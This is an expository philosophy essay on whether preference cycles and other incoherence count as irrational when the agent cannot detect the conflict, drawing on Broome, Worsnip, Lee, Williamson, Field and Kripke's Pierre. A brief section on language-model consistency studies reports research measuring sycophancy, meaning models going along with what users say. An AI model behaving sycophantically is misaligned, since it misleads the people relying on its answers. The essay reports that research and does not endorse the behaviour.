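# Are incoherent preferences irrational when the agent cannot detect the inconsistency?

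## Coherent preferences and the ways an inconsistency can stay hidden

Preferences are incoherent when no single ranking of the options fits them all. For example, someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Philosophers and economists commonly treat this pattern as a form of irrationality, and researchers have begun to look for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In textbook cases, the agent could notice the conflict with a minute's thought. In harder cases, an observer sees a conflict that the agent has no means of finding, perhaps because the agent does not realise that two names refer to the same thing or keeps no record of its earlier choices. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent is irrational. The answer also affects what researchers may conclude when a language model gives conflicting answers to questions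 it was never given together.

### Preferences and coherence requirements

A preference is a comparison between two options. An observer can infer an agent's preferences from its choices or ask for them. In *Utility Engineering*, a study of the values of language models, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that an agent who prefers x to y, and y to z, also prefers x to z. When both conditions hold, a utility function U can assign each outcome a number so that U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. Only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as 100, 5 and 0.

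An agent has a preference cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which would make U(A) greater than itself.

The cycle breaks a coherence requirement, a rule about which attitudes an agent may hold together, whatever the merits of each one. Philosophers call an agent structurally rational when its attitudes fit together, and substantively rational when it has the attitudes that the evidence and reasons support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates the difference with Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief Ravi should give up, but they can agree that his two beliefs do not fit together. Similarly, one can object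 to a cycle among A, B and C without any opinion on which of them is best.

According to the same entry, a philosopher or experimenter can judge whether an agent is coherent without knowing what information the agent has. Whether someone is wise to aim for medical school depends on what they know about the costs and the chances of success. But someone who intends to go, believes that going requires an entrance exam, and does not intend to take the exam is incoherent, whatever they know about medicine.

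If an evaluator can find an inconsistency in an agent's preferences without asking what the agent knows, the agent might have the inconsistency and be unable to find it. The entry records doubts about inconsistencies so subtle that only a complex proof would reveal them, and some philosophers respond that an agent is structurally irrational only if they recognise the conflict.

### A money pump and a Dutch book

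Cyclic preferences need not come from carelessness. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who chooses among a cup with one lump of sugar (A), a cup with two (B) and a cup with three (C). The drinker cannot taste a difference of one lump and prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same, and so prefers A to B and B to C. But the drinker can taste that C is sweeter than A and likes sweet coffee, and so prefers C to A.

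Suppose each preference is strong enough that the drinker would pay 1 to swap the worse cup for the better. The drinker starts with A, and a trader makes three offers in turn:

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | C | 1 |
| 2 | C | B | 2 |
| 3 | B | A | 3 |

The drinker now holds the original cup, has lost 3, and is willing to make the same trades again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with what it started with and less money.

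As it stands, the pump works only on someone who considers one trade at a time. A drinker who knew the whole plan could reason backwards from the third offer, where they would swap B for A. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave them with A. They prefer C, which they already have after the first trade, so they would stop there.

Gustafsson replies with a different sequence of offers, in which accepting any offer ends the dealing. The trader first offers to let the drinker keep A for a small fee. If the drinker refuses, the trader offers to swap A for B, and if the drinker refuses again, to swap A for C. The drinker would accept C at the last offer. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and since the drinker prefers B to C, they would accept B. Refusing to pay the fee therefore means ending up with B. The drinker prefers A to B even after the small fee, so they pay to keep a cup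 they could have kept for free. Foresight does not prevent this, and the argument depends on it, because the drinker has to predict later choices from known preferences. An agent that did not know its own preferences could not follow this reasoning.

The counterpart for beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money however things turn out. Suppose someone's credence, or degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.41 that it will not. By those credences, 60 is a fair price for a bet that pays 100 if it rains, and 41 is a fair price for a bet that pays 100 if it stays dry. Anyone who buys both spends 101 and collects 100. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti called credences incoherent when they are open to a Dutch book. A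 theorem shows that all credences that violate the axioms of probability are open to one.

Incoherent agents need not go broke, because they can refuse to bet and may never meet a clever bookmaker. Many philosophers therefore think that the sure loss reveals a fault in the agent's attitudes but doesn't cause it. Gustafsson also requires that the exploiter use no knowledge unavailable to the agent, because losing to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality.

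### Four ways to miss a conflict

An agent can fail to recognise that two descriptions refer to the same option. The best-known case is Saul Kripke's Pierre, which Bergman (2024) discusses in *Internalism and Culpable Irrationality*. Pierre grew up in France believing that "Londres" is pretty. He then moved to an ugly part of London and now believes that London is not pretty, without ever learning that the two names refer to the same city. If he likes pretty cities, his preferences may conflict too, because he may rank Londres above Lyon and Lyon above London.

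Sometimes an agent cannot identify its own attitudes or remember its past choices. A patient with severe memory loss might choose the beach over the mountains on Monday, the mountains over the city on Tuesday, and the city over the beach on Wednesday, without remembering any earlier choice.

An inconsistency can also stay hidden because it is too hard to work out, even when the agent is aware of all the attitudes involved. Someone who has no idea whether a complicated formula is a logical truth may give it a credence of 0.5, which exposes them to a sure loss if the formula is a logical truth. The bookmaker would need to know that it is one to arrange the bets, as would the agent to see the danger.

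Finally, the agent may not know the principle it breaks. Someone might think it 30 per cent likely that a neighbour is a teacher and 40 per cent likely that the neighbour is a teacher who plays chess, with both figures on the same sheet of paper, and never have met the rule that a combination cannot be more probable than one of its parts. (Knowing a rule and rejecting it is another matter. Some adherents of non-classical logics accept certain contradictions with their eyes open.)

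Different information would help in each case. Pierre may already understand transitivity, so a lesson on it would not help him, but a map would. The patient needs a diary. Neither would help the person with the formula, who needs a proof or the time to find one. So evidence that an agent understands a coherence requirement is not by itself evidence that it could have noticed its own violation.

### Not knowing and not being in a position to know

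All of these agents fail to know something, but not knowing about an inconsistency does not make it undetectable. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2022), in *Being in a position to know*, mention someone who knows p, knows "if p then q", and gets distracted. That person may not know q, though it is tempting to say they are in a position to know it. A shopper who has written two conflicting rankings on facing pages of a notebook, and has not compared them, is in much the same state. An undetectable inconsistency is a conflict among an agent's attitudes that the agent is not in a position to discover, so the shopper's conflict does not count as one.

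The boundary is harder to draw than the notebook example makes it seem. Timothy Williamson, who popularized the phrase "in a position to know", describes a fact that one is in a position to know as open to view, even if one has not yet seen it. In *Epistemic cans*, Kearl and Willard-Kyle test the idea on Albert, who sits in a windowless, soundproof study while it rains outside. Albert is not in a position to know that it is raining if we hold fixed the evidence he has in the study, but he is if we allow that he can get up and look. They hold that both answers are legitimate. On their view, being in a position to know something is being able to know it, and what people are able to do depends on which facts people hold fixed in a conversation. Similarly, a healthy adult who knows no Finnish can speak Finnish in one sense but not in another.

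A narrower conception, which they reject, counts only what the agent could learn by processing the evidence it already has. It gives a clear answer for Pierre and the patient, who each lack a piece of evidence. The complicated formula is harder to classify, because in one sense the agent already has everything a proof requires, but working it out might take a lifetime. Whether that inconsistency is undetectable depends on whether the agent's time and skill are held fixed along with its evidence, so a claim that a conflict is undetectable needs to specify what is held fixed.

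### Three verdicts

Critics of incoherence often switch between three claims without saying so: that the agent's attitudes are defective, that the agent is irrational, and that the agent is to blame.

Calling the attitudes defective is a claim about them as a set. If Pierre's two beliefs really are about one city, they cannot both be true, and no utility function can represent cyclic preferences. We can show this without knowing what the agent could have noticed.

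Something can be wrong with an agent's situation without the agent being irrational. In John Broome's example, Lois has no way of telling that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, yet nobody would call her irrational for eating it. It is an open question whether a hidden conflict among one's own attitudes is like the salmonella, since the conflict is in a sense inside the agent rather than on the plate. Bergman uses Pierre to show why the question is difficult. It is plausible that rationality forbids contradictory beliefs, that the city a belief is about can depend on facts outside the believer's head, and that people can tell by introspection whether they are being rational. If Pierre's two beliefs do contradict each other, at least one of those three claims must be false.

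A person can violate rationality without being to blame for it. Even culpabilism, Bergman's name for the view that people are answerable for at least some of their violations of rationality, allows for exonerating circumstances. A common view is that people are responsible only for failures that are due to them. Pierre could try as hard as he liked to find out whether Londres is London and still fail, because the information might not be available to him.

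The kind of blame also matters. Strandberg, in *Moral blame and rational criticism* (2022), describes Beatrix, a technician who deserves moral blame for planning a theft from the tax authority, though she plans it carefully and cleverly. Moral blame goes with resentment and words like "cruel", while rational criticism uses words like "foolish" and may serve to get someone to reconsider. Reconsidering would help the shopper with the notebook but not Pierre.

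### A model that answers each question afresh

Researchers can study these distinctions experimentally in language models. A session is one continuous exchange in which the model can read the earlier text. An independent query is a question that a researcher asks in a new session, where the model cannot see other questions or answers.

Many consistency tests use a very large number of short questions. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and told it to reply with a single letter. They sampled the answers independently and then looked for an order in the whole collection. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 statements, wrote each in seven strengths, and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, which comes to about 420,000 calls to the model.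 They test consistency because it is hard to trust an agent when an observer cannot use its choice in one case to predict its choice in the next. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a comparison of twenty models, adds the security concern that unstable preferences could open a system to Dutch books.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that repeated comparisons of this sort can produce cycles. When each comparison is an independent query, the model may prefer A to B in one session, B to C in another and C to A in a third. The evaluator can see all three answers, but the model never had more than one in view, so it is in a similar position to the memory patient, even if it could define transitivity.

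How closely a language model's behaviour matches its stated intentions can depend on whether it can still see what it said. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a questionnaire about how they intended to behave, then a task that measured the behaviour, either in the same session or in a new one with no record of the questionnaire. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what others say, stated intention and behaviour had a correlation of 0.47 within a session, but the correlation collapsed across sessions. On a test of implicit bias, the two remained related across sessions, which the researchers attribute to training having already fixed that behaviour.

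## Whether a requirement binds an agent who cannot detect the violation

Ines, the patient with severe memory loss, prefers the beach to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the beach. Suppose that whenever a nurse offers her the same pair, she gives the same answer for the same reasons, so the cycle does not come from a change of mind. She can think about only one pair at a time, and by the time the next pair comes up she has forgotten the last. The nurse writes her answers down and can see the cycle. Ines cannot discover it as long as her memory is poor and she has no notes, even though she understands transitivity and would agree that nobody should have cyclic preferences.

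Philosophers who study coherence would disagree about whether Ines has broken a coherence requirement. Those who think she has could still disagree about whether anyone may blame her for it.

### Requirements that depend only on the attitudes

John Broome, in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), states coherence requirements as rules about the attitudes an agent has at one time. For example, rationality requires that you do not intend to do something and at the same time intend not to do it. The rule has no condition about what you know of your own intentions, and Broome describes people who break such rules without noticing. In one case, which Lee quotes in *The Real Myth of Coherence* (2020), someone plans to be in London on 23 February for a seminar, later hears that there will be a tube strike that day, and decides to stay away without noticing the earlier plan.

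A transitivity requirement of the same form forbids an agent to have a preference cycle at any one time. Ines has one, so she violates it. Her memory loss cannot outweigh the requirement either, because these requirements are strict, which means that anyone who violates one has gone wrong in some way. An ordinary reason, by contrast, can be outweighed. Someone may have a reason to smoke because it is pleasant, but they do nothing wrong by not smoking if their health is a better reason.

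This sounds harsh, and the usual reply is that Ines has an excuse. A person with an excuse has broken a rule but does not deserve blame for it. Claire Field, in *Giving Up the Enkratic Principle*, gives the example of someone who steps on another passenger's toe in a crowded lift without knowing it is there. This person has broken the moral rule against causing pain for no good reason, but nobody should blame them.

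Timothy Williamson has worked out in more detail how excuses of this kind arise. If there is a norm that one should believe only what one knows, it is also good to be someone who generally complies with it, and to do on a given occasion what such a person would do. A brain in a vat, whose experiences all come from a computer, may believe that it has hands. It has no hands, so it does not know this and violates the norm. But it believes what a person who generally complies would believe in its position, and Williamson thinks this gives the brain an excuse but does not justify its belief. Ines has the same sort of excuse if someone with her memory who generally avoids preference cycles would have given the nurse the same answers. Her excuse for the same cycle would be much worse if she had a notebook and couldn't be bothered to open it.

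Ines can neither follow the requirement nor deserve blame for breaking it, but the requirement could still exist. Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?*, points out that there are facts about what Victorian etiquette required, even if nobody has a reason to comply with it as such. But people who criticise incoherence usually mean more than that it breaks a rule. Way (2022), in a review of Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*, doubts that we can criticise someone by a standard while denying that they had any reason to meet it. Calling a eulogy unfunny is no criticism, because the speaker had no reason to be funny. Way suggests that the incoherence of a combination of attitudes is itself a reason against having it. Ines would then have a reason that she cannot see, much as Lois has a reason not to eat the fish with salmonella in it.

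### Awareness as a test for incoherence

Worsnip defines a set of attitudes as incoherent if, by the nature of those attitudes, anyone who holds them all is disposed to give up at least one under full transparency. Transparency is full when the agent knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, without deceiving herself or compartmentalising them. She need not also recognise that they violate a requirement.

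Worsnip illustrates a preference cycle with a philosopher who has a free Saturday. He prefers working on an article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, because the article is important and he can write it in his pyjamas. He prefers volunteering to watching television, because the opposite choice would be callous. But he prefers television to the article, because after a long week the article looks like hard work and nothing obliges him to write it. If he had all three options vividly in mind and sincerely announced all three preferences, he would sound as if he were joking. Worsnip thinks the philosopher would feel pressure to revise one of them, and that if he did not, he would have three conflicting desires rather than three settled preferences. In practice he rules out volunteering first, then chooses television over the article, and never compares television with volunteering.

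Ines is always in this position. To apply the test to her, we imagine that she could keep all three preferences in mind and ask whether she would then be disposed to drop one. If she would, as anyone with these preferences would, then her preferences are incoherent now, even though she can't keep all three in mind. Similarly, a glass packed in foam is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it without the foam. Worsnip says that attitudes remain incoherent when transparency fails, and he expects most incoherence to involve some such failure, since people who see a conflict clearly tend to resolve it. So an evaluator classifies Ines's preferences by supposing that she is aware of all three together, but she doesn't need that awareness for the requirement to apply to her.

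The main difficulty for this account is clear-eyed weakness of will, which philosophers call akrasia. Someone may believe that they ought to give most of their earnings to charity and be fully aware that they don't intend to. Most philosophers who discuss coherence requirements regard this as incoherent, but the person is aware of both the belief and the lack of intention, and neither goes away.

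Worsnip could deny that such people really believe they ought to give the money, or deny that they are incoherent, but finds both answers too extreme. Worsnip instead argues that incoherence comes in degrees, and that akrasia is incoherent to a lesser degree. The disposition to give up an attitude is sometimes so strong that nothing can block it, but a weaker disposition may not show itself. This preserves the definition but makes the test less useful, because an evaluator who sees someone calmly keep two attitudes can no longer infer that the attitudes are coherent. It makes little difference in Ines's case, since Worsnip treats transitivity as a case where the disposition is strong.

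An agent may also see a conflict and have good grounds for keeping it. In *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality*, Daoust imagines Anna, who knows that the objective probability of some claim is 0.6 but cannot get her credence in it below 0.8. Her credences would add up to 1 if she had a credence of 0.2 that the claim is false. But if we measure the inaccuracy of that second credence by the square of its distance from 1 if the claim is false, and from 0 if it is true, then given what Anna knows, a credence of 0.2 has an expected inaccuracy of 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64, or 0.28, while a credence of 0.4 lowers it to 0.24. So she is disposed to choose 0.4, knowing that her credences then add up to 1.2. Worsnip could answer, as with weakness of will, that she still has some disposition to make her credences fit and that her limitation blocks it. Either way, Anna's problem is the reverse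 of Ines's, since she can detect the inconsistency but the only repair open to her would raise her expected inaccuracy.

Fink, in *What (in)coherence is not*, considers combinations of attitudes that could not survive awareness. Suppose you intend to fix your car but do not believe that you intend to. Once you become aware of this combination, you believe that you intend to fix the car, so the combination is gone and the test cannot be applied to it. A defender might add that attitudes are incoherent only if it is possible to become aware of them, since people are answerable only for what they could become aware of. Fink rejects this as ad hoc, because some such combinations do seem incoherent, for instance if you also intend that, if you intend to fix the car, you will believe that you do. The amendment would not help Ines, because it exempts only attitudes that it is conceptually impossible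 to be aware of, and she could become aware of hers if a doctor cured her memory.

### Attitudes that are not in use

Lee agrees that some combinations of attitudes cannot survive when they are all in plain view, and concludes that nobody ever violates a coherence requirement. The argument depends on a distinction between attitudes that are occurrent, meaning that the agent is using them in thought or action at the time, and attitudes that are dormant, like most of what a sleeping person believes. It runs roughly as follows:

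1. If a coherence requirement applies to dormant attitudes, then anyone whose dormant attitudes break it is irrational.
2. Anyone who is irrational is open to personal criticism, of a kind that reflects badly on them as blame does.
3. People can have conflicting dormant attitudes without being open to personal criticism.
4. So coherence requirements do not apply to dormant attitudes.

Lee supports the third step with everyday cases. At midnight you decide to make an omelette for breakfast, knowing that this means breaking eggs. In the morning you realise you are about to miss a conference deadline. You work on your paper until lunchtime without thinking about breakfast, and never form an intention to break any eggs. You intend an end without intending what you know to be a necessary means, but it would be strange to think badly of you. Lee compares this to someone who is listening to loud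 music through headphones and doesn't hear a child drowning in a lake that is normally quiet. They are able to hear a scream, but the circumstances make that ability very hard to use.

Lee thinks the person with the omelette is not open to even a little criticism, because the lapse does not reflect their choices, values or character. Perhaps some automatic process should have updated their intentions, but a breakdown in that process would be no more open to criticism than catching the flu.

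Lee thinks that attitudes cannot conflict if they are all occurrent. If someone says that they intend to visit a friend at three, that they can only get there by taking a cab now, and that they do not intend to take one, we would doubt that they really intend to visit. We would easily understand them if they only wanted to visit. Lee concludes that a coherence requirement never applies to an agent who breaks it, so these requirements are not norms but descriptions of how beliefs and intentions work.

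Lee's argument covers beliefs and intentions, but it extends naturally to preferences, and Lee mentions the transitivity case with approval. Ines never uses her three preferences together, so on Lee's argument no requirement applies to her.

One might object that an attitude can guide what people do while they are unaware of it. In another of Broome's examples, you used to keep the whisky under the bed and now keep it behind the fridge, but when you go for it without thinking, you head for the bedroom. It seems wrong to ignore a belief that is guiding what you do. But Lee counts a belief as occurrent if it is in use, whether or not you notice it, so the belief that sends you to the bedroom is occurrent and only the belief about the fridge is dormant. The objection is stronger if both beliefs are in use at once. Suppose you walk to the bedroom while telling a guest over the phone that the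 whisky is behind the fridge. Lee would have to say that you don't really believe one of the two, perhaps because the walk is only a habit. That may be right about the whisky, but it is less convincing as a general rule.

Ines's preferences can also jointly harm her even if she never uses them all at once. A money pump would work on her, because each trade involves only one pair of holidays. Lee can say that Ines's state of mind is unfortunate or less than ideal, but someone who uses "irrational" for attitudes that do not fit together will think that this concedes her irrationality in other words. They will also reject the second step of the argument, since the idea of an excuse is that a violation need not reflect badly on the person. Lee presents the argument as conditional on that step and acknowledges another tradition, in which rational requirements describe an ideal reasoner and ordinary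 people fall short of them without being open to criticism.

### Failing to respond to reasons

Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord hold that being irrational means responding wrongly to the reasons one has available. For example, someone is irrational if they believe that the cat is on the mat despite having sufficient evidence that it is not. *The Essence of Structural Irrationality* (Fink 2023) explains that, on this view, attitudes are incoherent when they guarantee at least one such failure. Nobody's evidence supports both a claim and its negation, so anyone who believes both has at least one belief that they have decisive reason not to have.

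On this view, Ines's rationality depends on whether each preference fits the reasons available to her when she forms it, not on whether she can detect the conflict. If she preferred the beach on Monday when she could see from the brochures that the mountains suited her better in every respect she cares about, she was irrational on Monday, and she didn't need to remember anything to avoid it. But if the three holidays are equally good, and it is permissible to prefer either of two equally good things, then each of her preferences is permissible. She has not failed to respond to any reason, even though her preferences form a cycle.

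Fink raises the same difficulty with an example about intentions. Someone intends to recover from a deep trauma, intends not to smoke, and believes on good evidence that they cannot recover without smoking. Each attitude may be permissible, but together they are incoherent. A defender of this view could reply that aims change a person's reasons. Before settling on recovery, the person may be free to pursue it or not, but afterwards they have decisive reason to take the necessary means. It is not obvious how this would work for Ines, who has preferences but has not settled on anything. Fink also argues that the assumptions behind the view implausibly imply that people go against a decisive reason whenever they intend something they regard as optional.

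Beliefs raise a similar problem. Field describes a doctor who makes a correct, well-supported diagnosis and then learns that they have been awake for 36 hours. The doctor's evidence still supports the diagnosis, but it also suggests that the doctor is too tired to judge what the evidence supports. It may therefore support both "the patient has the disease" and "my evidence does not support that the patient has the disease". Rosa argues in *Coherence and Knowability* that if this is possible, the reasons view cannot explain what is wrong with believing both. Lord and Kurt Sylvan reply that someone in a conflict of this general kind should suspend judgment on both questions. Field objects that this means giving up the principle that people should believe what their total evidence supports.

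Kiesewetter and Lord have an access condition, but it applies to reasons, not conflicts. Both also treat irrationality as something we criticise a person for, so on their views Ines cannot be both irrational and completely excused.

### What incoherence reveals about an agent

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio denies that there are coherence requirements. In her view, incoherent people usually go wrong by showing bad dispositions or a lack of competence. For example, a would-be lifeguard might be tested in a simulation so realistic that he takes it for a real pool. If a simulated swimmer shows signs of drowning and he does nothing, he fails the test, even though nobody was in danger and he had no real reason to jump in. He fails because nobody can be disposed to respond to real drownings but not to perfect imitations of them, so he would also do nothing if a real swimmer were drowning. Similarly, someone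 who believes they ought to do something but doesn't intend to do it may be lucky that the belief is false, but they would still lack the intention if it were true.

Lasonen-Aarnio develops the theory for beliefs and intentions. We can apply it to Ines's preferences by looking at how she chooses. If she considers each pair carefully and would correct herself as soon as she saw all three answers, she may have the best dispositions available to someone with her memory. If she would dismiss the nurse's notes, her dispositions are worse, even though her three preferences are the same.

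*The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio 2021) describes other people whose attitudes conflict although they seem to have managed them well. In one case, an oracle tells you that if you believe a certain claim, rationality requires you to believe it, and if you don't, rationality forbids you to. You think you believe it, but nobody is perfectly reliable about their own mind, and in fact you don't. You conclude that rationality requires the belief, so you lack a belief you think you ought to have. As far as you can tell, you have done nothing wrong, because you thought you would meet the requirement whether or not you believed the claim.

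A critic might ask what is wrong with being incoherent only where every option is permissible, since a disposition that shows itself only in choices between equally good holidays would never lead to a bad choice. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that forming an intention breaks the tie. Someone who could equally well cook soup or pasta, and decides on soup, now has more reason to cook soup, and fails to respond to that reason if they make no effort to get the ingredients. This reply, too, works better for intentions than for preferences.

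The theory also implies that two agents with the same preference cycle can deserve different verdicts. Someone who thinks incoherence is a matter of how attitudes fit together will count this against the theory. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks it matches how people judge such cases, since their judgments depend heavily on the background.

### Williamson's argument against guaranteed access

Some philosophers have hoped to avoid hard cases like Ines's by limiting requirements to what agents can know about themselves. According to Hawthorne and colleagues, Niko Kolodny holds that incoherent people are always in a position to know that something is wrong. On his view, someone who believes both a claim and its negation can always tell that they have at least one belief without sufficient reason.

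Williamson's argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) is a serious obstacle to this idea. He calls a condition luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are. Feeling cold seems to be luminous. In Williamson's example, a man feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning he pays attention to whether he feels cold. Williamson divides the morning into moments a millisecond apart.

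1. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Then at every moment when the man feels cold, he knows that he does, since he is attending to the question.
2. He cannot notice any difference from one moment to the next. If he knows at one moment that he feels cold, he is almost as confident a millisecond later. If he no longer felt cold then, this confidence would be misplaced, and his nearly identical confidence a millisecond earlier would have been too unreliable to be knowledge. So if he knows at one moment that he feels cold, he still feels cold at the next.
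3. At dawn he feels cold.
4. By step 1, he knows at dawn that he feels cold. By step 2, he feels cold a millisecond later. By step 1 again, he knows that too, and so on through the morning.
5. So he feels cold at noon, which is false.

Williamson accepts the second and third steps but rejects the first. He concludes that at some moment the man feels cold but is not in a position to know it. The same argument applies to almost any condition that a person can gradually pass out of, except trivial ones, such as those that hold in every case or in none.

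Having a preference cycle is a condition of this sort. Suppose someone with a normal memory has such a cycle, and over a morning one of the three preferences fades into indifference, so that they no longer have a cycle. If the argument is sound, at some moment they have the cycle but are not in a position to know it.

The second step is the controversial one. Selim Berker objects that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold may be so closely connected that both stop at the same moment, in which case the man's confidence is never misplaced. Amia Srinivasan defends the step. Even if the step is correct, the argument establishes unknowable cases only near a boundary, where a preference has almost disappeared. It does not show that a strong and stable conflict like Ines's can stay hidden. We know that hers can only because of what we stipulated about her memory.

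The argument counts strongly against the rule that a coherence requirement is genuine only if agents can always know whether they comply with it. Hardly any requirement meets this condition, so the rule would exclude nearly all of them. Field points out that it does not help to make the requirements depend only on how things seem to the agent, since feeling cold already depends only on that, and agents still cannot always know whether they feel cold.

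Williamson's argument does not refute a weaker rule, on which a requirement binds an agent on a particular occasion only if the agent is then in a position to know about the violation. Under this rule, the requirement would not bind Ines. But being in a position to know something can also be gained or lost gradually, so the argument applies to that condition too. Some agents will be just barely in a position to know about a violation without being in a position to know that they are. The requirement binds them, but they cannot tell that it does. So the weaker rule does not guarantee that people can always find out what rationality requires of them, even if that was the reason for adopting it.

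Fink defends a condition of the weaker kind. On this theory, attitudes have conditions of success. A belief succeeds only if it is true, and a preference for A over B may succeed only if A is better than B in some respect. No three options can each be better than the next in a circle, so at least one preference in such a cycle must fail. Fink thinks this failure makes someone irrational only if they are also able, at least to some degree, to identify that something is wrong with their attitudes. Ines is not able to, so she is not irrational on this version of the condition. Fink's more detailed version, however, concerns what someone could detect by using their full logical abilities, and there is nothing wrong with Ines's logic. Whether she is also cleared on that version depends on whether those abilities include a memory good enough to collect the premises.

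### Coherence as a sign of blamelessness

Field instead uses Williamson's conclusion to argue that we should separate what rationality requires from what people deserve blame for. If people cannot always know whether they comply with a requirement, blaming them for every violation would be too harsh.

Field argues against the enkratic principle for beliefs, which requires people either to believe what they think they ought to believe or to stop thinking they ought to believe it. Suppose that rationality forbids contradictory beliefs, whatever the believer thinks. A first-year student takes a logic course from a teacher who is convinced that some contradictions are true. The teacher's arguments are good but misleading, and by the end the student reasonably believes that rationality sometimes requires believing a contradiction. The student then sees some graffiti that reads, "The writing on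 this wall is false." The ban on contradictory beliefs now conflicts with two other principles. The student should believe what the evidence supports, including that rationality requires believing a contradiction in this case. The enkratic principle then requires the student to believe the contradiction.

Field gives up the enkratic principle and instead treats a match between people's beliefs and their beliefs about what they ought to believe as a sign that they are epistemically blameless, one that other facts can override. A lazy student who ignores the course and finds the idea of true contradictions silly has beliefs that match, but hasn't earned much credit for them. A diligent student who follows the arguments and accepts their conclusion, but can't quite bring herself to believe the contradiction, is blameless even though her beliefs don't match.

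One objection is that it sounds absurd to say "it is raining, but I ought not to believe that it is raining", which suggests that rationality forbids the combination. Field replies that our sense of absurdity is too coarse for us to tell whether the speaker has violated a requirement or merely done something blameworthy. Hawthorne and colleagues add that assertions are a poor guide to hidden beliefs, because people who cannot tell that they believe something do not usually assert it. This is also a reason for caution about Worsnip's and Lee's arguments, which both rely on how odd it would sound to announce conflicting attitudes, something Ines is never able to do.

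Field gives up one principle but is willing to keep others, such as the ban on contradictory beliefs, which apply regardless of what the agent can know. Field's view therefore doesn't imply that all coherence requirements are only signs. If transitivity is a requirement that applies in this way, Ines violates it but is blameless, as those who appeal to excuses also conclude.

### Sorting the disputes

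Most of these theories were not designed with preference cycles in mind, but applied to Ines they give the following results.

| View | Does Ines violate a coherence requirement? | Is she open to blame or personal criticism? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broome, with Williamson on excuses | Yes | No, she has an excuse |
| Worsnip | Yes | The definition leaves this open |
| Lee | No, her preferences are never all in use | No |
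| Kiesewetter and Lord | Only if a preference goes against reasons she has | Yes, in that case |
| Lasonen-Aarnio | No, there are no such requirements | Only if she shows bad dispositions |
| Fink | No, if poor memory counts as being unable to detect the conflict | No, on the same condition |
| Field | Yes, if transitivity is a requirement | No |

We can sort the disagreements by imagining that the nurse gives Ines a diary that she never opens. She still has the same three preferences and still doesn't use them together, so Broome, Worsnip and Lee have no reason to change their answers in the first column. But her excuse is now much weaker. If a disagreement about Ines disappears once we add the diary, it was about blame. Questions about blame include whether she was too busy or too ill to notice, and whether anyone could have expected her to check.

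Broome disagrees with Kiesewetter and Lord about whether a cycle among equally good options involves any failure, and the diary does not settle that. It also does not settle whether akrasia is incoherent or whether Anna should make her credences add up to 1. These disputes are about the requirement. Lee's disagreement with Broome is too, but it depends on a claim about blame, that nobody can be irrational without being open to personal criticism. Someone who rejects that claim can accept everything Lee says about the omelette and still hold that Ines's preferences violate a requirement.

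## How the description of the options creates or removes an inconsistency

The nurse who found a cycle in Ines's answers assumed that there were three holidays to choose from, and Ines would have agreed. In other cases the agent would count the options differently from the evaluator, and the evaluator sees a conflict only because of the evaluator's own way of counting.

### One city under two names

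Kripke introduced Pierre in *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979). Pierre picks up English in London from neighbours who know no French, so nobody tells him that "Londres" and "London" are the same city. He still says "Londres est jolie" in French, but in English he says "London is not pretty". He sees no conflict because he assumes that the ugly city he lives in is different from the enchanting one he heard about in France.

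Kripke derives the conflict from two principles that people rely on all the time. The first is that a normal speaker who sincerely agrees with a sentence after reflection believes what it says. The second is that if a sentence is true, so is its translation. Together they imply that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that London is not pretty.

It is hard to deny that Pierre has both beliefs. He certainly had the first one in France, and he has not changed his mind about anything. Now suppose an electric shock wiped out his French and everything he learned in France. He would then be just like his neighbours, who believe that London is not pretty. A shock that only destroys memories cannot give him a new belief, so he must already have had the second belief. But then he contradicts himself, even though he might be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass. Kripke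 thinks it would be wrong to convict Pierre of inconsistency, because "He lacks information, not logical acumen", but offers no solution to the puzzle.

More reasoning would not help Pierre. Suppose all he had said in French was that if New York is pretty, London is too. Together with his English belief that London is not pretty, this implies that New York is not pretty. But as long as Pierre thinks there may be two cities, drawing that conclusion would be a fallacy. More facts about London might not help either. He could learn under each name that the city is the capital of England and contains Buckingham Palace, and conclude that "England" and "Angleterre" are different countries.

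The puzzle can also arise with a single name. In another of Kripke's cases, Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a Polish statesman called Paderewski, without realising they are the same man. He believes both that Paderewski had musical talent and that Paderewski had none. So an evaluator cannot assume that an agent takes two questions to be about the same thing just because they use the same word.

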